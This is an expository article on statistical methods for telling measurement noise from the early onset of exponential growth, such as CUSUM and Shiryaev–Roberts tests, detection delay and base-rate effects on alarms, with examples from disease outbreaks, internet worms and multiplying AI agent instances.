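# Telling measurement noise from the early onset of exponential growth

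## Why early exponential growth looks like measurement error

Exponential growth is growth in proportion to what already exists. Each infected person infects others, or each running copy of a program starts more copies, and the total doubles in a roughly constant time. While such a process is small, an observer usually sees it only as part of a larger count of reports, connections or running programs. Most of these are ordinary, and the count rises and falls from hour to hour anyway. To detect the growth early enough to act, the observer must work out from a slight rise in the count whether something has begun to multiply.

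Many of the statistical methods come from factories. *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks* (Unkel, Farrington and colleagues, 2011) traces several of them to the control chart that Walter Shewhart published in 1931 for spotting faults in production. Health agencies now apply such methods to case reports, sometimes to hundreds of series at once. The same problem arises with internet worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and may start further agents). In all three cases, the number of new arrivals depends on how many are already there, and the arrivals appear in the data mixed with unrelated background activity. For agents, the relevant counts are instances (running copies) and compute use (in processor-hours, tokens or cost).

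The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Computational threat detection* describes searching genetic data for any sequence that keeps becoming more common. The project reasons that a dangerous pathogen has to become abundant, whatever its biology. It lists sensitivity and false positives among the method's unsolved problems.

### Four explanations of a small rise

A count slightly above normal may reflect chance, instrument error, a real but one-off burst, or compounding growth.

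Independent events sometimes cluster by chance. *Lesson 6* of a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives the example of four adults with cancer in one neighborhood. The cases may alarm residents but still be within the number expected for a population of that size and risk.

Instrument error includes any error introduced between an event and its reported count, including by the people who fill in the forms. CDC attributes some increases in reported cases to changed reporting procedures, a new case definition, publicity, better diagnostics, laboratory mistakes, or a new physician who reports more consistently. A college town can also see more cases because students have returned. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2016), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, note that an abnormal count can point to an outbreak or to a malfunction in data transmission. Errors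 can also hide growth. In autumn 2021, an English laboratory gave people false negative Covid results. The Epidemiology Modelling Review Group (EMRG), which estimates the epidemic's growth for the UK government, left that laboratory's data out of its models, but warned in its 3 November statement that its past growth estimates might still change (EMRG, 2021).

A one-off burst is a real increase, but the events in it do not produce more events. In Massachusetts in 2001, a restaurant employee with hepatitis A exposed customers of a sandwich shop. The first customers fell ill in the week of October 28, illness peaked a week later, and the last known case began in the week of November 18. These cases all fit within the 35-day spread that a single exposure to hepatitis A allows. Importation, the arrival of cases or copies from outside, can produce a similar rise and fall.

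In compounding growth, events cause more events. In theory, the curve then shows successively taller peaks one incubation period apart, though CDC adds that few real epidemics look like this. Growth can also die out by chance while there are still few events.

A burst and compounding growth are hard to tell apart because both are real increases, so checking the instrument will not help. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, shows that the total level of activity cannot distinguish them even in principle, because a suitable surge of outside arrivals can produce the same curve as self-amplification. The timing of individual events differs, however, because events triggered by earlier ones follow them at characteristic lags and outside arrivals do not. Sornette simulated 200 records with a fivefold surge of arrivals and no compounding growth, and a method that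 used the lags mistook the surge for growth in 2.5% of them. Letting the method also consider an outside surge cut this to 0.5%, but reduced its detection of genuine growth from 78% to 71%.

Those figures are better than one should expect from live monitoring, because the method used the whole record, including the end of the episode, and the correct typical lag between parent and offspring. When Sornette set that lag at twice its true length, the simpler version of the method misclassified the surge as growth in 34% of records.

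### Baseline, noise and growth rate

The baseline is the level and pattern a count should show when nothing new is happening. Health departments usually estimate it from the preceding weeks or months, or from the same season in earlier years. Noise is variation in the count that does not come from the growing process.

The simplest model of noise is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. The variance of the count then equals its mean, so a baseline of 100 events an hour has a standard deviation of 10, and about two thirds of readings fall between 90 and 110. Real counts usually vary more than this, which is called *overdispersion*. *Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026), a study of fitting epidemic models to case counts, treats overdispersion as normal in reported data. One common formula multiplies the variance by a constant φ, so φ = 4 raises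 the standard deviation in the example from 10 to 20. Another, the negative binomial, sets the variance at μ + μ²/k for a mean of μ. With k = 10, a value the study uses in its simulations, the standard deviation is 33.

An exponentially growing process is proportional to exp(rt), where r is the growth rate, and its doubling time is ln 2 divided by r. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) estimates r as the change in the logarithm of the count from one reading to the next, which requires no theory of how the disease spreads.

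The reproduction number R is the average number of new cases, infected machines or copies that each existing one produces. It carries no information about time. The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022) points out that two diseases can both have R = 2 while one takes days to pass on and the other takes years. Converting between R and the exponential growth rate r requires the generation time T, the average time from one case to the next case it produces. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* (de Wit, Dellar and colleagues, 2026) uses R = exp(rT), which is exact if every generation takes the same time. If generation times instead follow an exponential distribution, as in Sornette's model, then R = 1 + rT. For something that doubles every hour with a mean generation time of one hour, the two formulas give R = 2 and R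 = 1.69. A monitor that only has to predict how soon a count will be large can therefore use r without estimating R.

Neither quantity is easy to estimate from small numbers. In one of Sornette's simulated runs, the true R was 1.10, but three successive fits to the growing stretch gave 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32. The corresponding estimates of r were two to four times the true value. With a true R of 1.40, the fits were 1.37, 1.38 and 1.40, so the method works once growth is strong, but by then the process is large. *Sub-exponential Growth Dynamics in Complex Systems* (2025), which tracks the spread of new words, describes the opposite error. At low counts, noise can hide slow growth altogether, and a fitted curve shows a flat stretch where growth had already begun.

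A large background also hides growth, even when counts are high. On 17 December 2021, UKHSA estimated that new Covid infections in England were growing by between 0% and 2% a day. Two days earlier, EMRG (2021) had reported that the new Omicron variant was doubling about every two days, which is 41% a day. The UKHSA estimate was lower partly because it ran two to three weeks behind transmission and partly because it averaged growth across all variants. If a variant makes up 1% of infections and grows by 41% a day while the others stay level, the total grows by 0.4%. By 7 January the published range had risen to between 3% and 6%.

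### A process that doubles every hour

Suppose the baseline is 100 events an hour with a standard deviation of 10. At hour zero a new process begins, adding 1 event an hour and doubling hourly. The average readings are then 101, 102, 104, 108, 116, 132, 164 and 228. The first four are within one standard deviation of the baseline, so they don't look odd. Even without the new process, noise would produce a reading of 116 or more about one hour in eighteen.

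A common rule raises an alarm when a reading is three standard deviations above the baseline, here at 130. The process adds 30 events after log₂ 30, or about 4.9, hours. If the standard deviation is 20, it has to add 60, which takes 5.9 hours. Doubling the noise costs exactly one doubling time, and this holds for any growth rate and any starting size. (These are average times. When the process has just reached the limit, noise puts about half of the readings below it.)

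One doubling time sounds cheap, but the process is twice as large at the end of it, and each further hour of waiting doubles it again:

| Hours after reaching the limit | Process size, noise SD 10 | Process size, noise SD 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 an hour | 60 an hour |
| 1 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 240 |
| 3 | 240 | 480 |
| 5 | 960 | 1,920 |

The size of the baseline matters because it affects the noise. With a baseline of 10,000 events an hour and pure Poisson noise, the standard deviation is 100 and the process needs 8.2 hours to reach the limit. If the noise is instead a fixed 10% of the baseline, the process needs 11.6 hours, and by then it adds 3,000 events an hour.

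### The price of a single-reading threshold

Detection delay and mean time to false alarm describe how well an alarm performs. Detection delay is the time from the change point, the unknown moment when the process behind the data changes, to the alarm. It only has meaning if no alarm has gone off before the change, and *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a study of radio signals, measures it on that condition. The mean time to false alarm, γ, is the average time a test runs before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, says the usual aim is to minimize the average delay while keeping γ above a tolerable level.

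With a threshold on single readings, one setting controls both the false alarm rate and the detection delay. If the noise follows a normal distribution, limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline give one false alarm in about 370 readings. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* derives this standard figure for statistical process control, which deals with the same problem in factories. A monitor that watches only for rises gives half as many false alarms, one every 741 hours or about one a month. That is tolerable for one series, but an agency that watches 100 of them gets a false alarm every seven and a half hours. Lowering the limit to 120 would catch the growing process 35 minutes sooner but would raise a false alarm in each series about every two days.

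These rates also depend on estimating the noise correctly. If an operator assumes Poisson noise and sets the limit at 130, but the true standard deviation is 20, the limit is only one and a half standard deviations above the mean. False alarms then occur about every 15 hours.

A single-reading rule also discards weak signs of growth, such as the readings of 108 and 116 at hours three and four, because neither crosses the limit. Unkel and colleagues expect rules of this type to do well on large outbreaks that start suddenly and less well on gradual ones. *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a teaching page from the statistics software maker JMP, compares methods on a related problem, detecting a lasting shift of one standard deviation. The ordinary chart takes 44 readings on average to signal the shift, while a cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which adds up evidence across readings, takes about 10.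 Adding extra rules to the ordinary chart also reduces the average to 10, but makes false alarms far more frequent.

### Why most alarms are false

γ does not give an operator the probability that a particular alarm is real. That depends also on how often growth begins at all, which is the base rate. Bayes' rule combines the two: the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if growth has begun than if it has not.

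*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the rule with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 99 (0.99 divided by 0.01). It raises the odds of being ill from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 101, or roughly a 1% chance.

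Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. If a detector catches all 20 and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of the break-in records, that share falls to 58%. If false alarms instead rise to one per 1,000 harmless records, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson assumed these frequencies rather than measuring them, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. When real events are rare, the false-alarm rate affects the share of correct alarms much more than the detection rate does.

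The same arithmetic applies to the hourly count. Suppose a growing process begins once a year on average, the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm always eventually detects the growth.

| Alarm limit | One false alarm per | Time for growth to reach limit | Process size then | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (2 SD) | 44 hours | 4.3 hours | 20 an hour | 0.5% |
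| 130 (3 SD) | 31 days | 4.9 hours | 30 an hour | 8% |
| 140 (4 SD) | 3.6 years | 5.3 hours | 40 an hour | 78% |

On these numbers, the highest limit looks worthwhile, since waiting one extra doubling turns an alarm that is nearly always false into one that is usually true. But this depends heavily on the assumed noise. If the standard deviation is really 20, the limit of 140 gives a false alarm every 44 hours, and the share of true alarms falls back to 0.5%. Unkel and colleagues warn that the normal distribution is usually a poor fit to surveillance counts, especially when the baseline is low. The length of the wait also depends on the doubling time, so for something that doubles weekly, it is a week.

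Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate each one. Ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, but acting on every one is expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes a compromise in which the operator waits before responding.

How much waiting helps depends on the doubling time. Suppose the reading at hour five is 132. If chance produced it, the next reading should be near 100. A steady burst should give about 132 again, and hourly doubling should give 164. With a standard deviation of 10, one more reading will usually distinguish between these explanations, but by then the process, if it is doubling, will have grown from 32 events an hour to 64. If the process doubles once a day, the next hourly reading should be about 133, which looks the same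 as a steady burst. The operator then has to combine many more readings to tell the two apart before the process doubles again.

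## Sequential tests and how quickly they can detect growth

With a sequential test, an operator updates a running score after every reading and raises the alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score can add up many readings that each look ordinary alone. The time this saves depends on how fast the signal grows, and is almost none if the signal doubles between readings.

### The likelihood ratio

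Suppose readings average 100 with a standard deviation of 10 when nothing is happening, and would average 110 after a change. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a baseline mean μ and a shift of size s, the likelihood ratio for a reading x is

exp[(s/σ²)(x − μ − s/2)]

which here is exp[0.1(x − 105)]. A reading of 121 is about five times more probable after the change than before it. A reading of 97 is less than half as probable, and 105, halfway between the two means, favors neither.

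If the readings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The logarithms of these ratios are easier to work with because they add. On this scale, a reading of 121 scores 1.6 and a reading of 97 scores −0.8. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. According to the lemma, among all tests with a given rate of false positives, the one that compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold misses the fewest real changes. But the lemma covers a single decision between two fully specified possibilities, and a monitor doesn't know when the change began.

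### CUSUM

Ewan Page's cumulative sum test, CUSUM, dates from the 1950s and deals with the unknown starting time. Before a change the scores are negative on average, and afterwards they are positive. A plain running total would therefore sink for as long as nothing happened, and a real change would first have to make up all the lost ground. Page's remedy was to restart the total from zero whenever it turned negative:

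Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

Here ℓₙ is the score of reading n, and the alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. The table shows an invented run that uses the numbers above. Its last column is for the Shiryaev–Roberts test, described below.

| Hour | Reading | Score ℓ | CUSUM W | Shiryaev–Roberts R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 108 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
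| 3 | 101 | −0.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 112 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 109 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 6 | 121 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 57 |
| 7 | 104 | −0.1 | 2.6 | 52 |
| 8 | 118 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 195 |
| 9 | 115 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 534 |

With a threshold of 4.6, CUSUM raises the alarm at hour nine, although no reading came near the usual three-standard-deviation limit of 130. The final value of 4.9 is the sum of the scores since hour four, when the total last left zero. The last six readings are therefore exp(4.9), or about 134, times as probable if a shift began at hour four than if there was no shift. No other starting hour gives a higher ratio. Restarting from zero is thus a quick way to try every possible onset and keep the one that fits best.

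The threshold of 4.6 is ln 100. Setting b = ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm. A γ of 100 hours would be far too low for real use, but it keeps the example short.

Xie and colleagues give a harder case, in which the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, a change too small to see on a plot of the readings. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 signaled the change 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it had already produced a false alarm at reading 112.

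### The Shiryaev–Roberts test

CUSUM keeps only the best-fitting onset. The Shiryaev–Roberts test instead adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets, again with a simple recursion:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) · exp(ℓₙ), starting from R₀ = 0

The 1 stands for the possibility that the change began with the current reading. The alarm goes off when R reaches γ.

This test also makes it easiest to see why the thresholds work. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of a reading averages 1, so R grows by 1 per reading on average. R therefore takes at least γ readings on average to reach γ. The same guarantee covers CUSUM because a sum of positive numbers is never smaller than its largest term, so R reaches γ no later than W reaches ln γ.

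In the table, R passes 100 at hour eight, an hour before CUSUM's alarm. But CUSUM with a threshold of ln 100 also gives fewer false alarms, so the earlier alarm doesn't show that R is faster. A fair comparison requires both tests to have the same actual false alarm rate.

### What each test is optimal for

Each test is the best one by a different criterion. Among all tests with the same lower limit on γ, CUSUM has the shortest average delay in the worst case, where the onset time and the readings before it make that delay as long as possible. According to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes*, Gary Lorden proved this in 1971 for very large γ, and George Moustakides proved it for any γ in 1986. The paper extends the result to processes observed continuously, including Poisson processes whose rate changes.

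Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic criterion, which uses the delay for the worst onset, averaged over the earlier readings given that no alarm has yet gone off. The Shiryaev–Roberts test comes within a constant of the shortest possible delay by this measure, however large γ is. Albert Shiryaev's original version is for a change that has a fixed, known chance of beginning at each reading, and it minimizes the average delay for a given probability that the alarm is false. As the chance of the change beginning at each reading goes to zero, Shiryaev's statistic becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic.

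According to Xie and colleagues, even the single-reading threshold is optimal in one sense, because it gives the highest probability of catching a change at the first reading after it happens.

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts probably matters little in practice. Their detection delays are the same to first order, and errors in the assumed baseline, discussed below, affect performance far more. All the optimality results in this group also assume that the readings follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. A growing process violates this assumption because its distribution keeps changing after growth starts.

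### Delay for a fixed shift

The average score per reading after the change measures how quickly evidence builds up. If f₀ is the probability density of readings before the change and f₁ the density after it, this is the average of ln(f₁/f₀) over readings drawn from f₁, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and written D. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For a shift of s in the mean of normal noise with standard deviation σ, D = s²/(2σ²), so halving the shift reduces D to a quarter.

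CUSUM's total has to climb to about ln γ and gains D per reading on average, so the delay is roughly

ln γ / D

To first order, no test with the same γ can have a shorter delay than this. For a shift of 5 events an hour when σ is 10, D is 0.125, and a γ of 10,000 hours (one false alarm in about 14 months) gives a delay of about 74 hours. Raising γ to 100 million hours doubles ln γ, which increases the delay to about 147 hours.

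### Delay for a growing signal

Now let a process begin at time zero and add A·exp(rt) events an hour to the baseline, where r is the growth rate. At time t the information arrives at a rate of A²·exp(2rt)/(2σ²) per hour. Because the shift enters as a square, this rate grows twice as fast as the process, in the sense that its exponent is 2r. The total from the onset to time T is

A²(exp(2rT) − 1) / (4rσ²)

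Setting this equal to ln γ and solving for T gives the approximate delay:

T ≈ (1/2r) · ln(1 + 4rσ² ln γ / A²)

For a process that starts at one event an hour and doubles every hour, with σ = 10, the detection delay is about 5.7 hours when γ is 10,000 hours and about 6.2 hours when γ is 100 million hours. The stricter false alarm standard adds about half an hour to the delay here, compared with 73 hours for the fixed shift.

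Doubling σ adds one doubling time to the delay, just as it does for a single-reading threshold. Squaring γ adds about half a doubling time, whatever the growth rate. When r is very small, the formula reduces to the fixed-shift delay, 2σ² ln γ / A².

Slower growth takes longer to detect, but the process is smaller when the alarm goes off:

| Doubling time | Delay, γ = 10,000 hours | Process size then | Delay, γ = 100 million hours | Process size then |
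|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.7 hours | 50 an hour | 6.2 hours | 71 an hour |
| 1 day | 81 hours | 10 an hour | 93 hours | 15 an hour |
| 1 week | 14 days | 4 an hour | 17 days | 6 an hour |

The reason is the number of readings per doubling. With hourly readings, the latest one holds about three quarters of the information so far if the process doubles hourly, but 6% if it doubles daily. The rest is in earlier readings, which a single-reading rule does not use.

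The growth rate determines whether a sequential test is worth having. An operator using single readings would set the limit at 137 to get a γ of 10,000 hours. For hourly doubling, that rule raises the alarm after 5.7 hours on average, the same as the formula's figure for the best sequential test. For daily doubling, the rule has a 50% chance of having raised the alarm by about hour 109, when the process adds 23 events an hour. The sequential test's figure is 81 hours, more than a day sooner, when the process is less than half that size.

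All these delays are first-order approximations. They assume that evidence arrives smoothly at its average rate, and they leave out random variation in individual readings, the wait for the next reading, and the extra delay from not knowing the onset. They also assume that A and r are known and that the process grows smoothly, which isn't true while it consists of only a few events. The resulting errors are larger than the difference between 5.7 and 6.2 hours, but smaller than the difference between 6 and 74 hours.

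*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives the general theory behind the formula. The theory allows the distribution to keep changing after the onset, and g(n) is the total information in the first n readings. The main theorem shows that, as γ grows, no test can have a worst-case average delay shorter, to first order, than the number of readings at which g reaches ln γ. A better statistic cannot lower this bound, so an operator who wants a substantially earlier alarm has to reduce the noise or find a count in which the growing process stands out more.

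The bound holds for any signal whose total information grows fast enough, roughly faster than ln n. Exponential growth easily meets this condition. A signal that fades after the onset may not, and the theorem does not apply if the information per reading falls off like 1/n.

Liang and colleagues derive a delay of (1/2r)·ln(2σ² ln γ / A²) for a normal mean that grows exponentially. Their model differs slightly because the whole mean grows, instead of a small addition to it, and readings come in discrete steps. With the numbers used above, their expression gives 5.4 hours instead of 5.7. The difference comes from constants inside the logarithm, which don't matter to first order when γ is very large.

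### Tests designed for growth

A test can reach the bound only if its score accounts for the growth. If the onset was at reading k, the expected addition at reading i is A·exp(r(i − k)), which replaces the fixed shift s in the likelihood ratio. A high reading then counts for much more late in the supposed growth than early. As before, the test statistic is the largest total over all possible onsets k.

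Page's recursion no longer works, because the score of a reading now depends on which onset the operator is considering. Liang and colleagues show this with three readings, 1, 0 and 10, in a model where the mean starts at 1 and grows by a factor of e per step. After the second reading, the low value makes an onset at reading 2 fit better than one at reading 1. After the third, an onset at reading 1 fits better, since a process that began earlier would have grown large enough to produce a 10. CUSUM with a fixed shift can safely discard everything before its last restart, but here the operator has to keep the old readings because a later one can make an earlier onset the best fit again.

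A practical option is the window-limited CUSUM, which considers only onsets within the last m readings. It still achieves the lower bound if m is at least as long as the expected delay. In one set of simulations, the mean started at 0.1 and grew by about 49% per step, in noise with a standard deviation of 100. Windows of 12, 25 and 100 readings performed almost identically, even though 12 was shorter than the expected delays. So a slightly too short window seems to do little harm when growth is fast, presumably because the most recent readings carry most of the information. When the simulated signal decayed instead, short windows made detection noticeably slower.

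Brucks, Banerjee and Mishra (2023) arrived at nearly the same statistic in *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object*, which deals with detecting space debris or missiles whose signal strengthens as they approach. They define an "exploding process" as a series of independent readings, each drawn from a distribution that favors higher values than the one before. Their test, EX-CUSUM, uses the maximum over onsets just described, but without the window. By the Shiryaev–Roberts argument given earlier, a threshold of ln γ again guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ.

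Brucks and colleagues prove that EX-CUSUM has the shortest possible delay, to first order, if the average information per reading settles at a finite value I. The delay is then ln γ / I, as for a fixed shift. In their worked example, the mean levels off at π/2 standard deviations. Under unlimited exponential growth, the information per reading increases without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply, although the false alarm guarantee still does. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli's result is the one to rely on for exponential growth.

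### When the cost of delay grows too

Minimizing the average delay makes sense if every hour of delay does the same harm. When a process is growing exponentially, the tenth hour does much more harm than the first, so rare long delays can account for most of the expected harm. Two tests might both take six hours on average to detect a process that doubles hourly. If one always takes exactly six hours, the process will be 64 times its original size at detection. If the other takes either two or ten hours with equal probability, the average size at detection will be 514 times the original.

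Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, reworked the theory with a penalty that grows exponentially with the delay. He derived the optimal tests and found that CUSUM "can be arbitrarily unfavorable" by comparison. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* explains that this happens when the penalty accumulates too fast relative to the information that separates the two distributions. However, a simple adaptation of CUSUM is optimal under the new penalty.

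The adaptation is easiest to see in *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000), which minimizes the probability of a false alarm plus c times the average of exp(α × delay) − 1, for a signal observed continuously. Shiryaev's test weighs every possible onset by its likelihood ratio and prior probability. The optimal rule multiplies each weight by exp(α × time since that onset) and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. An early onset therefore counts for more than its probability alone would justify, because the damage is already large if that onset is the true one.

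A recent theorem gives the direction of the effect, but not its size, for a much wider class of problems. Ye Liang's *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that if the penalty for a false alarm stays the same and the penalty for delay is higher at every point, the optimal alarm comes earlier or at the same time. (Yuchen Liang, cited for the window-limited tests, is a different author.)

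Poor's result is less worrying for someone monitoring exponential growth than the phrase "arbitrarily unfavorable" suggests, if the monitored count includes the growing process itself. Poor and Beibel both consider a change to a new, fixed distribution, so information arrives at a constant rate while the penalty for delay grows exponentially. If the count itself grows as exp(rt), the information per hour grows as exp(2rt), which is faster than a penalty proportional to the size of the process. The bad case is a monitor that measures only a flat side effect, such as a constant trickle of error messages from something that is multiplying unobserved.

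The delay formula also implies that the size of the process at the alarm is approximately σ·√(4r ln γ), so squaring γ makes it only about 41% larger. In theory, that increase is enough to reduce false alarms from one in 14 months to one in 11,000 years. But nobody can check the second figure against records, and it depends entirely on the assumed noise distribution holding far out in its tail, where real counts are least likely to follow it.

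### Unknown growth rate and onset

In practice an operator knows neither r nor A. The usual solution is the generalized likelihood ratio, which uses whichever plausible values of the unknowns make the data most probable. The operator computes the total score for each combination of a possible onset in the window and a growth rate on a grid, then bases the alarm on the largest total. With 25 onsets and 50 growth rates, that is 1,250 totals per reading, which a computer can calculate easily.

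Searching over onset times largely removes the need to search over the starting size A. After the first few readings, an exponential process that starts twice as large looks like one that started one doubling time earlier, and noise hides those first readings anyway.

Trying many growth rates gives noise more chances to match one of them, so the threshold has to rise. Liang and colleagues derive a correction that becomes negligible relative to ln γ as γ grows, and prove that the corrected test achieves the same first-order delay as if the growth rate were known. In their simulations, a search over 50 growth rates between 0 and 0.5 detected growth nearly as quickly as a test given the true value of 0.4. The mixture test instead averages the likelihood ratio over the possible growth rates, with weights chosen in advance. Xie and colleagues report that it too can be optimal to first order, for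 practically any choice of weights. Neither test has a simple recursion in general.

*Quickest Detection of COVID-19 Pandemic Onset* (Braca, Gaglione and colleagues, 2020) derives a recursion from even weaker assumptions. Its mean-agnostic sequential test, MAST, uses the ratio of today's new cases to yesterday's as its reading xₙ. A mean ratio below 1 implies decline and one above 1 implies growth, but the test doesn't require the mean to have a particular value or stay constant from day to day. It does assume normal noise with a known standard deviation σ.

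The construction applies the generalized likelihood ratio to each day separately. Take a day with a ratio of 1.2. Under the hypothesis of growth, the best-fitting mean is 1.2 itself, a perfect fit. Under the hypothesis of decline, the mean can be at most 1, so the best available fit misses by 0.2. The log of the likelihood ratio is then 0.2²/(2σ²). For a ratio of 0.8 the roles reverse and the score is the same size but negative. Adding up the scores and restarting at zero gives

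Tₙ = max(0, Tₙ₋₁ ± (xₙ − 1)²/(2σ²))

with a plus sign if xₙ is above 1 and a minus sign if it is below. For σ = 0.1, a ratio of 1.1 adds 0.5 and a ratio of 1.2 adds 2.

An ordinary CUSUM for a mean that changes from 1 − a to 1 + a would add 2a(xₙ − 1)/σ² each day. MAST in effect replaces the unknown a with that day's deviation from 1, apart from a constant that the threshold can absorb. Allowing the unknown means to vary from day to day is a weaker assumption than holding them constant, but it makes the arithmetic easier. If they were constant, all the days would have to share one estimate, and the statistic could no longer be updated recursively.

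In simulations by Braca and colleagues, CUSUM performed better than MAST when the means were constant and CUSUM was given the correct values, as theory requires. MAST performed better when the means varied between 1 and 1 + 10a during growth, either at random or in a 75-day cycle. That comparison favors MAST somewhat, because the CUSUM was still set for a mean of 1 + a, far below the typical value. A CUSUM tuned to a larger shift might have done better. The very low false alarm rates in the comparison were also extrapolated along a straight line beyond the range the simulations could reach.

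A bigger limitation for early detection is that MAST models the count as purely multiplicative and treats additive noise as negligible. This is reasonable once the growing process makes up most of the count, but not when a small process sits inside a large background. In the earlier example of a process doubling hourly on a baseline of 100, the average reading rises from 108 to 116 between hours three and four, a ratio of 1.07, while noise alone gives the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.14. Successive ratios also share a reading, so one high count pushes the first ratio up and the next one down. Subtracting the baseline first doesn't help much, because the remainder is small and very noisy.

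### Wrong baselines and correlated readings

All of these tests compare the readings with a model of the baseline, so their guarantee on false alarms depends on how accurate that model is. Small errors in the model matter more when a test adds up evidence, because the errors add up too. The table below shows the effect on a CUSUM set to detect a shift of 5 events an hour, with an assumed baseline of 100, an assumed standard deviation of 10 and a threshold of ln 10,000. The figures use Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for the average running time of such sums, which is less accurate for the last row.

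| What is really the case | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay for a real shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 16 years | 70 hours |
| The baseline is 103 | 9 days | 34 hours |
| The baseline is 97 | practically never | 830 hours |
| The standard deviation is 20 | 13 days | 53 hours |
| Successive readings have a correlation of 0.5 | 2 to 3 weeks | about 50 hours |

(The first row also shows how cautious the threshold is. It guarantees 14 months between false alarms and delivers 16 years.)

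An error of three events in a baseline of a hundred, less than a third of a standard deviation, is enough to ruin the test in either direction. The error hardly matters when growth is fast, since a process that doubles hourly adds about 50 events an hour by the time of the alarm. For a process that doubles weekly, the theoretical alarm comes when it adds only 4 an hour, which is achievable only if the baseline is known to within a fraction of one event. The long delays in the earlier table are therefore optimistic.

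Estimating the baseline from a short record similarly delays detection. In *Sequential detection framework for real-time biosurveillance based on Shiryaev-Roberts procedure*, Zamba and Tsiamyrtzis (2021) simulated series of 365 readings and set each test to have about a 5% chance of any false alarm in the series. They introduced a shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM with the true mean and variance took about 16 readings to detect the shift. A CUSUM that estimated both as it went along took 61.5 readings if the shift came after 10 ordinary readings, 22.9 if it came after 50, and 18.7 if it came after 100.

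Part of that delay comes from uncertainty in a short record. The estimates in this experiment also kept updating after the shift, so the higher readings gradually became part of the baseline. Any monitor that continually re-estimates its baseline would absorb slow growth in the same way. Leaving the most recent readings out of the estimate reduces the problem, but the monitor then adjusts more slowly to harmless changes in the background.

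Zamba and Tsiamyrtzis also tested a Shiryaev–Roberts version in which probability distributions replace the known variance and size of the shift. It took 15.6 readings to detect a shift that came after only 10 ordinary readings. This is fast, but the model centers the ordinary readings on zero, so the test did not have to estimate a baseline mean. For shifts of half a standard deviation after 10 ordinary readings, it was also much slower than the fully informed CUSUM, taking 67.7 readings rather than 43.9.

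When readings are correlated, so that a high hour tends to follow a high hour, several raised readings in a row are weaker evidence of growth than the same number of independent ones, but the sum gives them the same weight. A correlation of 0.5 between neighboring readings, fading geometrically with distance, triples the variance of a long sum. This is why the false alarms in the last row of the table come every few weeks instead of every 16 years.

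The theoretical fix is to score each reading against what would be expected from the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues describe a generalized CUSUM that does this with conditional probabilities, and a threshold of ln γ then works again under some technical conditions. In practice, this means building a forecasting model of the baseline alone and running the test on its errors. A model that can also follow recent trends will predict the growth too, leaving no errors to detect.

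With correlated data, γ may also be a poor measure of the risk of false alarms. Liang and colleagues point out that a long mean time to false alarm does not always imply a low probability of one soon, because the mean could combine very early alarms with very late ones. In their simulations of exponential growth with independent readings, false alarms arrived at a roughly constant rate, so γ was a fair summary. For dependent data, they suggest limiting the probability of a false alarm in every period of a given length, assuming none has occurred before that period.

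Even if false alarms occur at a constant rate, a γ of 10,000 hours, which is more than a year, leaves a 58% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) shows how to set the threshold from the acceptable probability of a false alarm instead. It proves that, for independent readings, the average of exp(W) grows at most linearly with the number of readings, whatever the two distributions are. A simple version of the argument gives a threshold of ln((n + 1)/p) for a probability of at most p of any false alarm in n readings. For a year of hourly readings and a 5% chance of any false alarm, that is about 12.1, compared with 9.2 for a γ of 10,000 hours. By the first-order formula, the higher threshold delays the detection of a process that doubles every hour by about 12 minutes.

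## Why the first few cases say little

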